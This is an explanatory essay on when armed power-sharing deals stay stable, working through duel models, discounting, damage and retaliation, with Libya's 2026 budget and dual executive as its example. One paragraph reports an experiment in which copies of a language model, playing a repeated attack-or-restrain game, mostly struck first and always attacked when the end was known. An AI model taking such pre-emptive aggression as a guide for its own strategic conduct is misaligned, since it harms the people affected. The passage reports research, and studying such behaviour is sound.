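# Whether Power-Sharing Holds Among Actors That Can Disable One Another

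## What armed power-sharing is and how its stability is judged

Armed power-sharing is an arrangement in which two or more parties divide control of something valuable, usually a state and its revenue, while each keeps forces that could remove the others. Such arrangements often follow civil wars and also occur inside military governments. In the simplest case, two commanders split a country's oil income, and each has an army with some chance of driving the other out in a single attack. The split lasts only as long as neither prefers to attack. Political scientists and economists have used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out when neither side prefers to attack. More recently, the same question has come up for states that could sabotage one another's AI projects.

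Libya in 2026 is close to the simple case. A civil war in 2014 left the country with one administration in the west and another in the east. In April 2026 their rival legislative chambers agreed on the first single state budget since 2013, worth 190 billion dinars (about $30 billion), according to Dawn's *Libya approves first unified state budget in 13 years* (2026). Nearly all of the country's income comes from oil, which brought in $22 billion in 2025, according to central bank figures in Africanews' *Libya to have first unified state budget in 13 years* (2026). In mid-June Abdulhamid Dbeibah, prime minister of the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, and Field Marshal Khalifa Haftar, the power behind the eastern administration, agreed to an arrangement that allAfrica's *Libya's Elite Pact* (2026) describes as effectively a dual executive.

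Libya's two rival camps did not merge their armies. Tabikha (2026) reported in *Libya's rival militaries hold landmark unification talks on home soil* that each side sent its own chief of staff to talks on military unification in Sirte in July. On 30 August the camps agreed to hold elections within 24 months, according to Ncube (2026) in *Libya's Rival Camps Sign a Roadmap With Haftar Inside It*. A month later, Africa Intelligence's *Dbeibeh reopens hostilities in oil war with Saddam Haftar* (2026) reported that the status quo was breaking down and Dbeibah was trying to gain control of the oil sector.

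### The prize and the strike

The simplest models treat everything the parties divide as one prize of size 1. Brams and Kilgour (2007), in *The Instability of Power Sharing*, call the two parties P and Q. P's power share is *a* and Q's is 1 − *a*, so *a* = 0.6 means P receives 60 percent of the prize for as long as the agreement lasts. Brams and Kilgour use assets to represent power, though they concede that money is only one part of it. The shares can come from a signed agreement, an expectation about who will get what, or an outside power that imposes them.

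It is hard to put a number on *a* in a real country. Under the Libyan budget, the Tripoli government handles salaries, subsidies and operating costs, which come to 120 of the 190 billion dinars, while a committee from all parties discusses priorities for development projects. Tripoli's share is not 63 percent, however, because much of the money is wages and subsidies for ordinary Libyans, and a faction that only passes them on gains less than one that can choose who receives them.

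The elimination probability *p* is the chance that one strike by P removes Q, and *q* is the chance that one strike by Q removes P. To "eliminate" a party means to shut it out of power. Arrest, exile or expulsion from the government would all count, since Brams and Kilgour say they do not mean literal death. "Disable" is the more natural word when the target is a capability, such as a missile force or a data centre, but it can also describe a milder loss. In the duel that Brams and Kilgour analyse, an eliminated party gets nothing from then on and a surviving rival takes the whole prize. If a party loses its headquarters but rebuilds within a year, its loss is smaller and the strike is worth less to the attacker.

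### Why nobody can enforce the deal

Two commanders with the strongest armies in a country cannot settle a dispute the way business partners can, through a court backed by the police, because enforcing a judgment against one of them would require the other's troops. Outside mediators can help, as the United States did when it mediated the Libyan budget agreement, but brokering a deal is a much smaller undertaking than promising to fight whoever breaks it.

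*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of formal work on conflict, treats peace agreements as incomplete contracts, whose terms the parties can write down but have great difficulty enforcing. One consequence is a commitment problem. Both sides prefer some deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and nobody can prevent that.

Disarming both sides, the obvious remedy, can remove the means of enforcing a power-sharing deal. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a deal shares power only if it divides the spoils and also shifts power so that the ruler would lose by going back on it. A ruler who hands out well-paid jobs that he can take back at will has shared only income. Strong institutions can sometimes impose that loss. Where institutions are weak, the partner has to rely on its own weapons, so a rebel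 group that disarms also gives up its means of holding the government to its promises.

The same guns can also be used to overthrow the ruler, which Meng and colleagues call the threat-enhancing effect. In Iraqi Kurdistan, one of their examples, the Kurds' Peshmerga militia made it risky for Baghdad to break its autonomy deals with the region. When the central government was weak, after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the existing Kurdish army and administration also made it easier for the region to break away in practice. A government post can have a similar effect. A defence minister has direct access to the officers who command troops, which protects the minister's position but also makes a coup easier. The deal itself therefore partly determines *p* and *q*, and terms that make a promise more credible may also raise the chance that a strike succeeds.

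### Expected value, patience and equilibrium

The expected value of an attack is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose P now holds half the revenue and is considering an attack with a 30 percent chance of winning everything and a 70 percent chance of losing everything. P's expected share is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. That is less than the 0.5 it already has, so P does better to keep the deal. Few attacks are all-or-nothing, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker still holds after a failed attempt. The calculation also assumes that P cares only about the average. A cautious commander who dreads ending up with nothing would want better odds than the calculation requires.

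Income arrives over many years, and most people value a payment now above the same payment later. The discount factor *r* is the value today of one unit received next period. With *r* = 0.9, a unit due next year is worth 0.9 now and a unit due in two years is worth 0.81. A patient party has an *r* near 1. Patience raises the value of both a long run of peaceful income and a long run of undivided income after a successful strike, so whether it favours peace has to be calculated.

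An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Armed power-sharing is stable, as the term is used here, when holding fire is an equilibrium, meaning that no party can do better by attacking while the others hold fire. A stable division of power can still be unfair. Stability also doesn't guarantee peace, because the same situation may have a second equilibrium in which each party attacks because the others do.

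First-strike advantage is how much better a party does by striking before its rival than by taking the first blow. A party can have a large first-strike advantage and still gain nothing by attacking. Suppose that P can expect 0.45 if it strikes first, 0.10 if Q strikes first, and 0.50 if the deal holds. P's first-strike advantage is 0.35, but P has no reason to attack as long as it trusts Q to keep the peace. If P thinks the chance that Q will strike first is greater than one in eight, P does better by attacking. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, adds that the commitment problem arises only if going first improves the odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, there is less room for a bargain, but the commitment problem does not arise.

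### Preemptive and preventive attack

A party makes a preemptive attack because it expects its rival to attack very soon, and a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. A commander who hears that the other army is fuelling its tanks tonight and attacks first is acting preemptively. If the commander attacks today because the other army will receive a fleet of drones in two years, the attack is preventive.

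Baliga and Sjöström point out that preemption requires a first-strike advantage, or at least a belief in one. If moving first brings no benefit, a commander who expects an attack can just as well wait and defend. Prevention requires only an expected shift in the balance of power. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, and it need not expect an attack, though people commonly assume it does. The commander without drones, for example, may foresee that in two years the other side will demand three quarters of the revenue instead of half, and that there will be no choice but to agree.

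A war can have both motives. The outbreak of the First World War is a standard example of preemption. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who held that in July and August 1914 each power feared that waiting would let the enemy land a decisive blow first. Fearon emphasises a preventive motive in the same crisis, German leaders' fear that Russian military power would keep growing. The historian Fritz Fischer thought that Germany had wanted to expand in any case. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common than preemptive ones, and he cites A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

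Governments and newspapers often call preventive strikes "preemptive" too. After Israel struck Iran in June 2025, 36th Parallel's commentary *Preventive versus pre-emptive strikes* (2025) argued that "preemptive" was the wrong word because Iran had not been about to attack and the targets were nuclear research and storage sites. If that account of the facts is right, the strike was preventive.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Longer warning times and forces that can survive a surprise attack weaken the case for preemption, but they do much less to reassure a party that expects to be outmatched in two years. That party needs some limit on what its rival will be able to demand. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away part of its new strength to provide such a limit, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial compensation this way.

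### Where the models come from

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational adversaries who both preferred peace could still go to war because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), which observes that the problem is logically the same as that of business partners who could each run off with the joint assets. This makes the problem similar to power-sharing.

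Fearon argued that because war destroys things both sides value, there should be some division that both would prefer to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents them from agreeing to such a division or keeping to it. Brams and Kilgour model an agreed division as a duel in which two players hold shares of a prize and either may shoot at the other. Their companion paper, *Stabilizing Power Sharing* (2007), compares players who fire in turn with players who fire at the same time.

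### Six checks

Together, these models suggest an order for examining a real arrangement. The first three checks rest on the assumption that two parties know each other's strength and motives. The later checks relax that assumption.

1. Does either side gain by striking first? This means comparing the expected value of an attack with the value of keeping the deal, separately for each party. A single "yes" is enough to endanger the deal, because the other party can see it coming.

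2. Would damage or retaliation cancel the gain? The surviving fraction *s* is the part of the prize left after an exchange of strikes that eliminates nobody, so *s* = 1 means no damage and *s* = 0 means total destruction. In Libya, where oil accounts for more than 95 percent of economic output, a war that shut the oil fields would push *s* down sharply for both camps. Retaliation depends on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing a first strike.

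3. Is there a division that both sides will keep? The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting. If the current split lies outside the range, moving a ministry or a revenue stream from one side to the other may repair it. If the range is empty, no transfer will.

4. What does each side fear? A party may doubt its rival's intentions today or worry about its rival's strength in a few years. Either fear can lead to an attack that the first three checks would not predict.

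5. How many parties are there? With three, an attacker has to consider what the bystander will do to a weakened winner. Even the Libyan case is not purely a contest between two, since the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and the United States have all taken part in mediation.

6. Does the real case meet the assumptions? Brams and Kilgour's duellists know *p* and *q*, notice when someone fires, and each act as a single decision-maker. A commander whose brigades may refuse an order to attack does not fit that description, and neither does one who cannot tell who carried out an act of sabotage.

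## Does either side gain by striking first, once or repeatedly?

The first of the six checks compares what a party expects from attacking with what it gets by keeping the deal. Brams and Kilgour make this comparison in a minimal setting, Model I, where two parties decide once whether to shoot, shooting itself carries no penalty, and a miss damages nothing. At least one party in this model always gains by attacking, however they divide the prize and however badly they shoot.

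### One exchange of fire

Suppose P fires first. With probability *p* it eliminates Q and takes the whole prize. If it misses, Q fires back, and with probability *q* Q eliminates P, which leaves P with nothing. If both miss, the old division stands and P keeps *a*. P's expected share from firing first is therefore

*p* + *a*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

By the same reasoning, Q's expected share from firing first is

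*q* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Only the prospect of a return shot can deter an attack here. If P knew that Q would never fire back, P's expected share from attacking would be *p* + *a*(1 − *p*), which is more than *a* for any values of *p* and *a*. But a party that survives an attack will always fire back, because a shot that carries no risk can only raise its expected share.

P holds its fire if *a* is at least as large as its value from firing first. Rearranged, the condition is *a* ≥ *p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). The right-hand side is P's chance of winning a fight to the finish in which it shoots first in every round, so P keeps the deal only if its share is at least that large. Q's condition is 1 − *a* ≥ *q*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

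The two conditions can never hold together. Adding the two first-strike values gives

*p* + *q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + *pq*.

In this model, at least one party gains by striking first whenever both have some chance of hitting. The two first-strike values then add up to more than 1, while the parties' shares add up to 1, so at least one value must exceed that party's share. The sum of the first-strike values does not depend on *a*, so moving revenue from one side to the other cannot make both parties content. Such transfers can help if shooting does damage.

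The extra *pq* is also the first-strike advantage. If Q fires first, P can shoot only if it survives, so its expected share is *p*(1 − *q*) + *a*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is *pq* less than if P fires first. The order of fire matters only when both shots would hit, which happens with probability *pq*, and then whoever shoots first wins everything. If the two fire at the same moment, P expects the same share as if it had fired second.

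Fearon argues that some division should be better for both sides than war because war is wasteful. When the parties in Model I fire in turn, nothing is wasted and their expected shares still add up to 1, so peace leaves no surplus to divide. Each party would still like to shoot first.

### A 60:40 split

Suppose P holds 60 percent of the prize and each side has a 30 percent chance of eliminating the other, so *a* = 0.6 and *p* = *q* = 0.3. Both sides survive one exchange with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

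| What happens | P's expected share | Q's expected share | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold fire | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| P fires first | 0.594 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| Q fires first | 0.504 | 0.496 | 1.000 |
| Both fire at once | 0.504 | 0.406 | 0.910 |

P would not attack a peaceful partner, because doing so would lower its expected share from 0.600 to 0.594. But Q can raise its expected share from 0.400 to 0.496 by shooting first, so it will shoot. P can foresee this, so it fires first, which gives it 0.594 instead of the 0.504 it would get by waiting.

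Even a slight suspicion that Q will attack would give P reason to strike first. Striking leaves P only 0.006 worse off if Q would have stayed peaceful and 0.090 better off if Q was about to fire, so P gains on average when the chance of an attack by Q is above one in sixteen.

Even if each side held half the prize, both would want to fire first, because whichever did so could expect 0.545 rather than 0.5. At these odds, a party needs about 59 percent of the prize to be content with its share, so no division can satisfy both.

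Judging whether this deal is stable, and who would start a war, requires checking both sides' incentives, but a common mistake is to check only one. An analyst who checked only P, the partner with the larger income, would correctly find that P had no reason to break the deal and might then call the deal stable. This is an easy mistake because the party with the larger share often looks like the one that matters. An analyst who checked only Q would rightly conclude that the deal is in danger but would expect Q to start the war, when P, though satisfied with the deal, has every reason to shoot first. People looking back at such a war might well blame P's greed and recommend limits on P that would have done nothing about Q's incentive.

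### Repeating the game

Real partners deal with each other repeatedly, and many people initially expect this to make them behave better. Brams and Kilgour's Model II repeats the duel in every period until someone is eliminated. A party that survives alone collects the whole prize in each later period, and the parties discount future income by the factor *r*.

For P, permanent peace is worth *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + ..., which adds up to *a*/(1 − *r*). Write *m* for (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the chance that both survive an exchange, and *V* for the value to P of a war in which it fires first in every period. With probability *p*, P wins at once and collects 1/(1 − *r*). With probability *m* nobody wins, P collects *a* for this period, and it faces the same situation again next period. So

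*V* = *p*/(1 − *r*) + *m*(*a* + *rV*), which gives *V* = [*p* + *ma*(1 − *r*)] / [(1 − *r*)(1 − *mr*)].

P keeps the peace if *a*/(1 − *r*) is at least *V*. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *r*)(1 − *mr*) gives *a* − *mra* ≥ *p* + *ma* − *mra*. The term containing *r* cancels, leaving *a* ≥ *p* + *ma*, the condition from Model I. Q's condition likewise reduces to its Model I condition. The two conditions are therefore incompatible here, as they were in a single exchange, however patient the parties are.

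Patience cancels out because a war gives each side a weighted average of its old share, which it keeps while the fighting is undecided, and its chance of final victory. Patience changes only the weights. In the 60:40 case, P's average of 0.6 and 0.588 can't exceed the 0.6 it already has, so P doesn't gain by fighting, however patient it is. Q does gain, because any average of 0.4 and 0.588 is more than its current 0.4.

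A more patient Q has a stronger motive to attack. Its average value per period from attacking rises from 0.496 in a single exchange to 0.527 when *r* = 0.5 and 0.572 when *r* = 0.9.

The derivation assumes stationary strategies, meaning that a party's choice depends only on its present situation. Each party therefore makes the same choice whenever neither has been disabled. This assumption rules out tit-for-tat, in which a party copies its opponent's last move, and it matters because most theories of cooperation depend on parties remembering earlier moves.

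Brams and Kilgour reply to this objection with a trigger strategy, under which a single attack sets off permanent fighting. They consider this a harsher threat than tit-for-tat, so if it fails to deter an attack, tit-for-tat fails too. After the first attack, the parties take turns firing until one is gone. But this is the same war whose value was just calculated, and the threat of it does not deter Q.

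The reply is weaker than it looks because the original attacker still fires first in every round of its own punishment. Suppose instead that both sides fire simultaneously in each period after the first attack. Some of those exchanges eliminate both, so part of the prize goes to nobody and the punishment becomes more severe. With equal shares, *p* = *q* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.9, a party can expect an average of 0.493 per period from attacking, slightly less than the 0.5 it gets from peace, so it does not attack. With *r* = 0.5, it can expect 0.511 and attacks. The threat is also credible, since a party under attack loses nothing by firing at the same time instead of afterwards.

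So patience can support armed power-sharing in this model if both sides shoot poorly and the punishment is simultaneous exchanges. But the margin is thin, and patience does not sustain power-sharing in the 60:40 case, where Q can still expect about 0.50 by attacking.

### Why elimination weakens the shadow of the future

Repetition supports cooperation in many other games. For example, two commanders might be able to cheat each other on the oil accounts but not remove each other. If both are honest, each gets 0.5 a year. A commander who cheats gets the full 1 that year, but trust then collapses and each gets 0.2 in every later year. Cheating therefore gains 0.5 now and loses 0.3 a year afterward, so both stay honest if *r* is at least 0.625.

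Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) gives a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any pair of actions that gives each of them more than the worst payoff an opponent can force on them. Players stick to these actions because the opponent can keep forcing that worst payoff on anyone who deviates.

If the cheat can also expel its partner, with certainty and for good, it collects 1 every year instead of 0.5. No value of *r* then makes honesty the better choice, because the only actor with a reason to punish the cheat is gone. If expulsion is only likely, the cheat still risks punishment, since the victim may survive and retaliate. But the cheat runs that risk for a limited time, and the reward for winning lasts indefinitely.

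*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023, revised 2025) models two countries that choose in each period how heavily to arm and then see each other's weapons. They either divide a resource in proportion to their arms or fight over it. Caro-Burnett and colleagues assume that diplomacy always finds the best equilibrium available, so wars in the model don't result from poor negotiation.

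When neither country can eliminate the other, the folk theorem applies: the threat of permanent hostility sustains disarmed peace once *r* reaches two thirds, even if fighting destroys none of the resource. Caro-Burnett and colleagues then add a randomly timed opportunity, visible to both countries, for the winner of a war to eliminate the loser at a fixed cost. If elimination is permanent and *r* is close to 1, the countries can cooperate until the opportunity arises, but no agreement survives it. They arm heavily and fight, and the winner then has the resource to itself and faces no further conflict.

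As *r* approaches 1, each country's expected payoff approaches a quarter of the resource per period, compared with half under disarmed peace. The difference is spent on arms. Making elimination more expensive can deter moderately patient countries, but not extremely patient ones, because they would bear the expense once and keep the gains forever.

If the loser eventually recovers, the model alternates between peace and conflict. Caro-Burnett and colleagues mention Napoleon's return from Elba and the rebuilding of Iraq's forces after 1991. The expected length of the loser's absence is therefore worth estimating in a real case. If a faction loses the capital but can retreat to its home region and come back in five years, its rival's victory is much less valuable than Model II assumes, and someone remains who can punish the attack.

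Patience encourages attack here but has no effect in Model II because the costs of peace differ. Brams and Kilgour's partners pay nothing to keep their guns. In most other models of this kind, the parties must pay for arms every year while a rival exists, and eliminating the rival ends that expense. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, reached a related conclusion about states that choose both how much to arm and whether to attack. These states can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but the option of war limits how far they can do so.

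### Firms that can bankrupt each other

Businesses face a version of the same problem, which economists have studied because it bears on cartels. Firms that share a market can keep prices high together, or one of them can start a price war to try to ruin the others. *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman 2017) adds to the standard theory of repeated competition the possibility that a firm may go bankrupt and leave permanently. In the model, each firm's financial strength is visible to everyone and changes partly at random, and stronger firms are more likely to survive a price war.

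Wiseman proved that sufficiently patient firms cannot collude if no new firms enter and certain other conditions hold. In every equilibrium, a price war begins almost immediately and continues until at most one firm remains. If two firms together earn no more than a monopolist would, the main condition is that a firm in its best possible position has a better than even chance of winning the price war.

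A firm that is strong today could expect to win more than half of the market's future profits by starting a price war now. If it waits, chance will eventually make its rival the stronger firm, and the rival will then be able to claim more than half. The weaker firm would promise a generous share in return for peace, but the promise isn't credible because the firm will prefer to fight once it becomes strong. This commitment problem creates a preventive motive to fight, even though neither firm is in long-term decline.

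One of Wiseman's examples from American business history is a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. Cornelius Vanderbilt's Union Line at one point cut its fare to zero and gave passengers a free dinner. The competing Exchange Line, which had much less money, collapsed.

Wiseman acknowledges that many industries have had several firms for decades, and the exceptions to the theorem are relevant to power-sharing. Some impatience can help, because firms then give the losses during a price war more weight relative to the distant monopoly. A firm may also earn more if its rival survives. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell slightly different products to different customers and together earn twice what either could earn alone, so they have no reason to fight. Brams and Kilgour assume that the survivor can enjoy the whole prize without its partner.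 Where only one faction can keep a port running or hold the loyalty of a region, the survivor of a duel would win a prize worth less than 1, and the sum of the two first-strike values would also fall.

### Testing the prediction in the laboratory

In ordinary repeated games, people cooperate more when the future matters more. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game would continue, and players cheated significantly less when the chance of continuing was higher. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation is more likely to arise when it can be sustained in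 equilibrium.

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, used Dal Bó's continuation probabilities and his way of matching players, but changed the game so that the loser of a conflict was eliminated. They recruited 72 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran three sessions of 24, and paid participants about $32 on average. The instructions used neutral words, "split" for settling and "flip" for fighting.

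Each pair competed for 100 points a round, and each player paid a fee of 30, which represented the cost of arms. If both chose to split, each received 50 minus the fee, or 20 points, in that and every later round. If either chose to flip, the fight cost 30 points and the computer picked a winner at random with equal chances. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, with no further fees. The loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing afterwards.

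The continuation probability, which is the chance of another round, corresponds to *r*. A fight wastes 30 points once but saves the two players a combined 60 points of fees in every later round, so fighting has the higher expected value when this probability is above one third. McBride and Skaperdas tested probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and recorded 384 decisions at each level.

| Chance of another round | Expected points, both split | Expected points, someone flips | Players choosing to flip | Pairs that settled |
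| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Players chose conflict more than twice as often when the game was likely to continue as when it was certain to end. In all three sessions, including one that ran the conditions in reverse order, conflict rose when the probability of continuing went from 0 to 0.5. The difference between 0.5 and 0.75 was too small to be statistically reliable, and McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some players' dislike of risk may have contributed. About a quarter of choices at a probability of 0 were for conflict even though it was plainly the worse option, so some players were confused or liked gambling.

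The result is good evidence that people notice the investment value of getting rid of a rival, but weaker evidence about whether repeated contact can restrain them. Each pair made a single decision that applied to all later rounds, so nobody could build a reputation or threaten punishment. Striking first also gave no advantage, because the computer's draw was fair no matter who had chosen to fight, so the experiment did not test whether people race to preempt.

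McBride and Skaperdas think the mechanism may help explain long civil wars. After several years of fighting, both sides have a fair idea of each other's strength and the war's toll, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they continue, but the chance of lasting dominance could still be a reason. They also suggest that people who identify with the distant future of an ethnic group or a religion may find it harder to settle. This extension is plausible, but an experiment with students playing for $32 cannot confirm it.

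People do not always fight when a strike can cripple an opponent. In a repeated laboratory game described in Abbink (2019), a strike almost wiped out the victim's earnings and removed its ability to strike back, yet a balance of power was effective in keeping the peace. However, only the player with more weapons could strike, so neither player could when their arsenals were equal. Brams and Kilgour's duel differs in that both players can shoot when their odds are equal.

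*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a similar game between two copies of a language model. In each period, both copies chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for a player was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being the only victim. The models did not know how many periods there would be. Across 80 games with four models, 65 percent ended in an attack, nearly always in the first period. When Chupilkin told the models that there were exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack. Standard theory predicts this when the ending is known, because restraint has no future to protect in the last period, and therefore none in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

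These games show how quickly restraint can fail when an attack leaves no later round for punishment. They can't show whether the models chose well, because Chupilkin gave the models only a ranking of outcomes. Without numerical values, there is no way to tell whether one successful attack is worth more than a long run of peace.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Brams and Kilgour's proof covers every division of the prize and every pair of elimination probabilities, but it is weaker than that sounds because it relies heavily on the assumption that attacking uses no resources. The two sides' gains from striking first always add up to *pq*, which is tiny when both sides shoot badly. With a 60:40 split and *p* = *q* = 0.01, Q gains about 0.002 by attacking. If moving troops into position used resources worth even half a percent of the prize, Q would not attack.

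At *p* = *q* = 0.3, Q gains 0.096 by attacking, so deterring it would take a much larger loss per shot, about a tenth of everything the two parties share. Damage to the prize can also deter attacks. In an experiment by Smith, Houser and colleagues (2014), cooperation rose by nearly a third when the destruction increased with how heavily the players armed.

The model makes the odd assumption that the parties return to the old division after a failed attack, so a commander who shells his partner's headquarters and misses keeps his ministries. If a failed attacker expected to lose its entire share, P would not attack whenever *p* was no greater than *a*, and Q would not attack whenever *q* was no greater than 1 − *a*. The 60:40 deal would then be stable. Cutting Q's share from 0.4 to 0.2 after a failed attack would be enough, because Q's value from attacking would fall to 0.398, below its current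 share of 0.4.

Someone has to enforce the cut in Q's revenue, and if Q's army is intact, P must win the fight that the agreement was meant to avoid. If Q is left with 0.2 and the same guns, it also has more reason to attack next time. The penalty is believable when a third party controls the money, such as a central bank that both sides depend on, and much less so when the two armies collect it themselves.

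Uncertainty about *p* and *q* does little to reduce the danger of a first strike. Brams and Kilgour point out that in Models I and II the parties don't need to know these values, only that at least one of them must have an incentive to shoot. Even pessimism about one's own strength may not prevent a war. Suppose the shares are equal and P believes that *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4. Attacking a peaceful Q would give P only 0.44, so it would rather keep its half. But by P's own estimate Q can get 0.64 by attacking, so P expects an attack and fires first. If Q is just as pessimistic about itself, the two will fight although neither wanted to, unless each learns of the other's doubts.

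Risk neutrality is a more fragile assumption. Brams and Kilgour suggest that risk-averse parties should sign a binding agreement not to shoot, but they see no way to enforce one. In a single exchange, the parties may not need one. Suppose each party values a share of the prize at its square root, so that 40 percent of the prize is worth 63 percent as much as all of it. Such a party cares a lot about having a secure income and less about doubling it. In the 60:40 case, Q's value is now 0.632 from keeping the peace and 0.610 from attacking. P's values are 0.775 and 0.680. Neither gains by attacking, so the deal holds without enforcement.

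Shooting first is still better than being shot at by the same 0.09, so either party would attack if it were worried enough that the other would, though this now takes much more worry. A risk-neutral P attacks once it sees a one in sixteen chance that Q will. The cautious P waits until it thinks an attack by Q is more likely than not. The cautious Q, which has less to lose, attacks once it sees about a one in five chance that P will.

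## How much damage and retaliation it takes to deter a strike

Factions that fight over a country usually wreck part of it. Models I and II do not include this damage, and in both, at least one party always gains by striking first. In Model III, Brams and Kilgour assume that an exchange of fire that eliminates nobody destroys part of the income at stake. Some deals then hold, but only if the damage is heavy and both sides are fairly poor shots. Retaliation that the attacker cannot prevent deters much better and works with far less destruction.

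### Damage to a stream of income

Model III is Model II with damage added. If the parties exchange fire and both survive, they still collect their shares for that period, but all later income shrinks to the fraction *s* of what it was. With *m* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) and *V* as the value to P of a war in which it always fires first, as before,

*V* = *p*/(1 − *r*) + *m*(*a* + *rsV*), which gives *V* = [*p* + *ma*(1 − *r*)] / [(1 − *r*)(1 − *mrs*)].

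P holds its fire if permanent peace, worth *a*/(1 − *r*), is at least as good as *V*. The condition simplifies to

*a* ≥ *p* + *ma*(1 − *R*), where *R* = *r*(1 − *s*).

Brams and Kilgour call *R* the discounted damage, meaning today's value of the part of next period's income that one fruitless exchange destroys. If an exchange destroys a quarter of the income and *r* = 0.8, then *R* = 0.2. Q's condition is the same with *q* in place of *p* and 1 − *a* in place of *a*. When *R* = 0, both conditions are the same as in Model I.

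Patience cancelled out of Model II, but here it favours peace because the damage reduces future income. With *r* = 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same loss of a quarter gives *R* = 0.1. A commander who expects to be out of office in a year has little reason to care about war damage to the oil fields.

Suppose that the shares are equal and *R* = 0.2. P is most tempted to attack when Q cannot shoot back, so setting *q* = 0 gives the strictest limit on *p*. P then does not attack if *p* is at most *R*/(1 + *R*), or about 0.17. The same limit applies to Q, so the deal is stable whenever both elimination probabilities are below it.

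If the two sides are equally accurate, each side's return fire gives it some protection, and the limit rises to √*R*/(1 + √*R*), or about 0.31. The deal fails if even one side's accuracy exceeds that limit. If *p* = 0.32, for example, deterring P would require *q* to be at least 0.34, but a Q that accurate would itself attack.

Between 0.17 and 0.31, the outcome depends on both numbers. If *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.05, P attacks because it has little to fear from a return shot. If Q improves its odds to 0.2, neither party attacks. Arming the weaker party can therefore stabilise a deal, but if Q's odds rose to 0.3, Q would attack.

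### A single prize at the end

In *Stabilizing Power Sharing*, Brams and Kilgour instead have the parties compete for a single prize, and nobody receives any of it while the fighting continues. The parties either share it at the start or shoot until at least one is eliminated, and a sole survivor takes whatever is left of the prize. This model fits a struggle for a throne or for control of a company better than one over monthly oil revenue.

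In a sequential exchange, a party that takes a hit cannot fire back. If P fires first in every round, it wins at once with probability *p*, and with probability *m* it faces the same fight over a prize worth *s* times as much. Its fighting value is therefore

*V* = *p* + *msV*, or *V* = *p*/(1 − *ms*).

P does not strike if *a* is at least *V*, which is Model III's condition with *s* in place of 1 − *R*. The same physical damage deters somewhat better here, because the parties don't discount it.

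Q's fighting value is *q*/(1 − *ms*). As in Model I, some division can satisfy both parties only if the two fighting values add up to no more than 1. This requires *s* to be no greater than

*s*_max = (1 − *p* − *q*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)].

At exactly *s*_max, only the division that matches the ratio of *p* to *q* holds. If *p* + *q* is greater than 1, *s*_max is negative, so no amount of destruction will stabilise any division.

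If each side has a 30 percent chance of eliminating the other, *s*_max is 0.4/0.49, or about 0.82, so an equal split holds if each fruitless exchange destroys at least about 18 percent of the prize. Q, the party that wanted to attack under the 60:40 deal, will accept its 0.4 only if 0.3/(1 − 0.49*s*) is no more than 0.4, which requires each fruitless exchange to destroy at least about 49 percent of the prize. Few factions could expect one round of fighting to ruin half the country, so this condition is hard to meet.

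These figures hold only if a party that wins with its first shot inherits everything intact. If the winning exchange did as much damage as a fruitless one, losses of about 19 percent would be enough to deter a strike under the 60:40 deal, and about 8 percent under an equal split. The losses needed therefore depend on how an attack would succeed. Arresting a rival in his bedroom leaves the refineries running, but an artillery battle for the capital may shut them down.

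### Retaliation that a hit cannot prevent

In a simultaneous exchange both shots land, so each party can eliminate the other in the same round. Brams and Kilgour compare this to a duellist who kills his opponent while dying himself. P now wins a round only if it hits and Q misses, and its fighting value is

*W* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *msW*, or *W* = *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *ms*).

With *p* = *q* = 0.3 and no damage, each side's fighting value is 0.21/0.51, or about 0.41, so an equal split is stable. Q's share in the 60:40 deal is slightly too small, but the deal holds if a fruitless exchange destroys about 3 percent of the prize. In a sequential exchange, 49 percent would have to be destroyed for the deal to hold.

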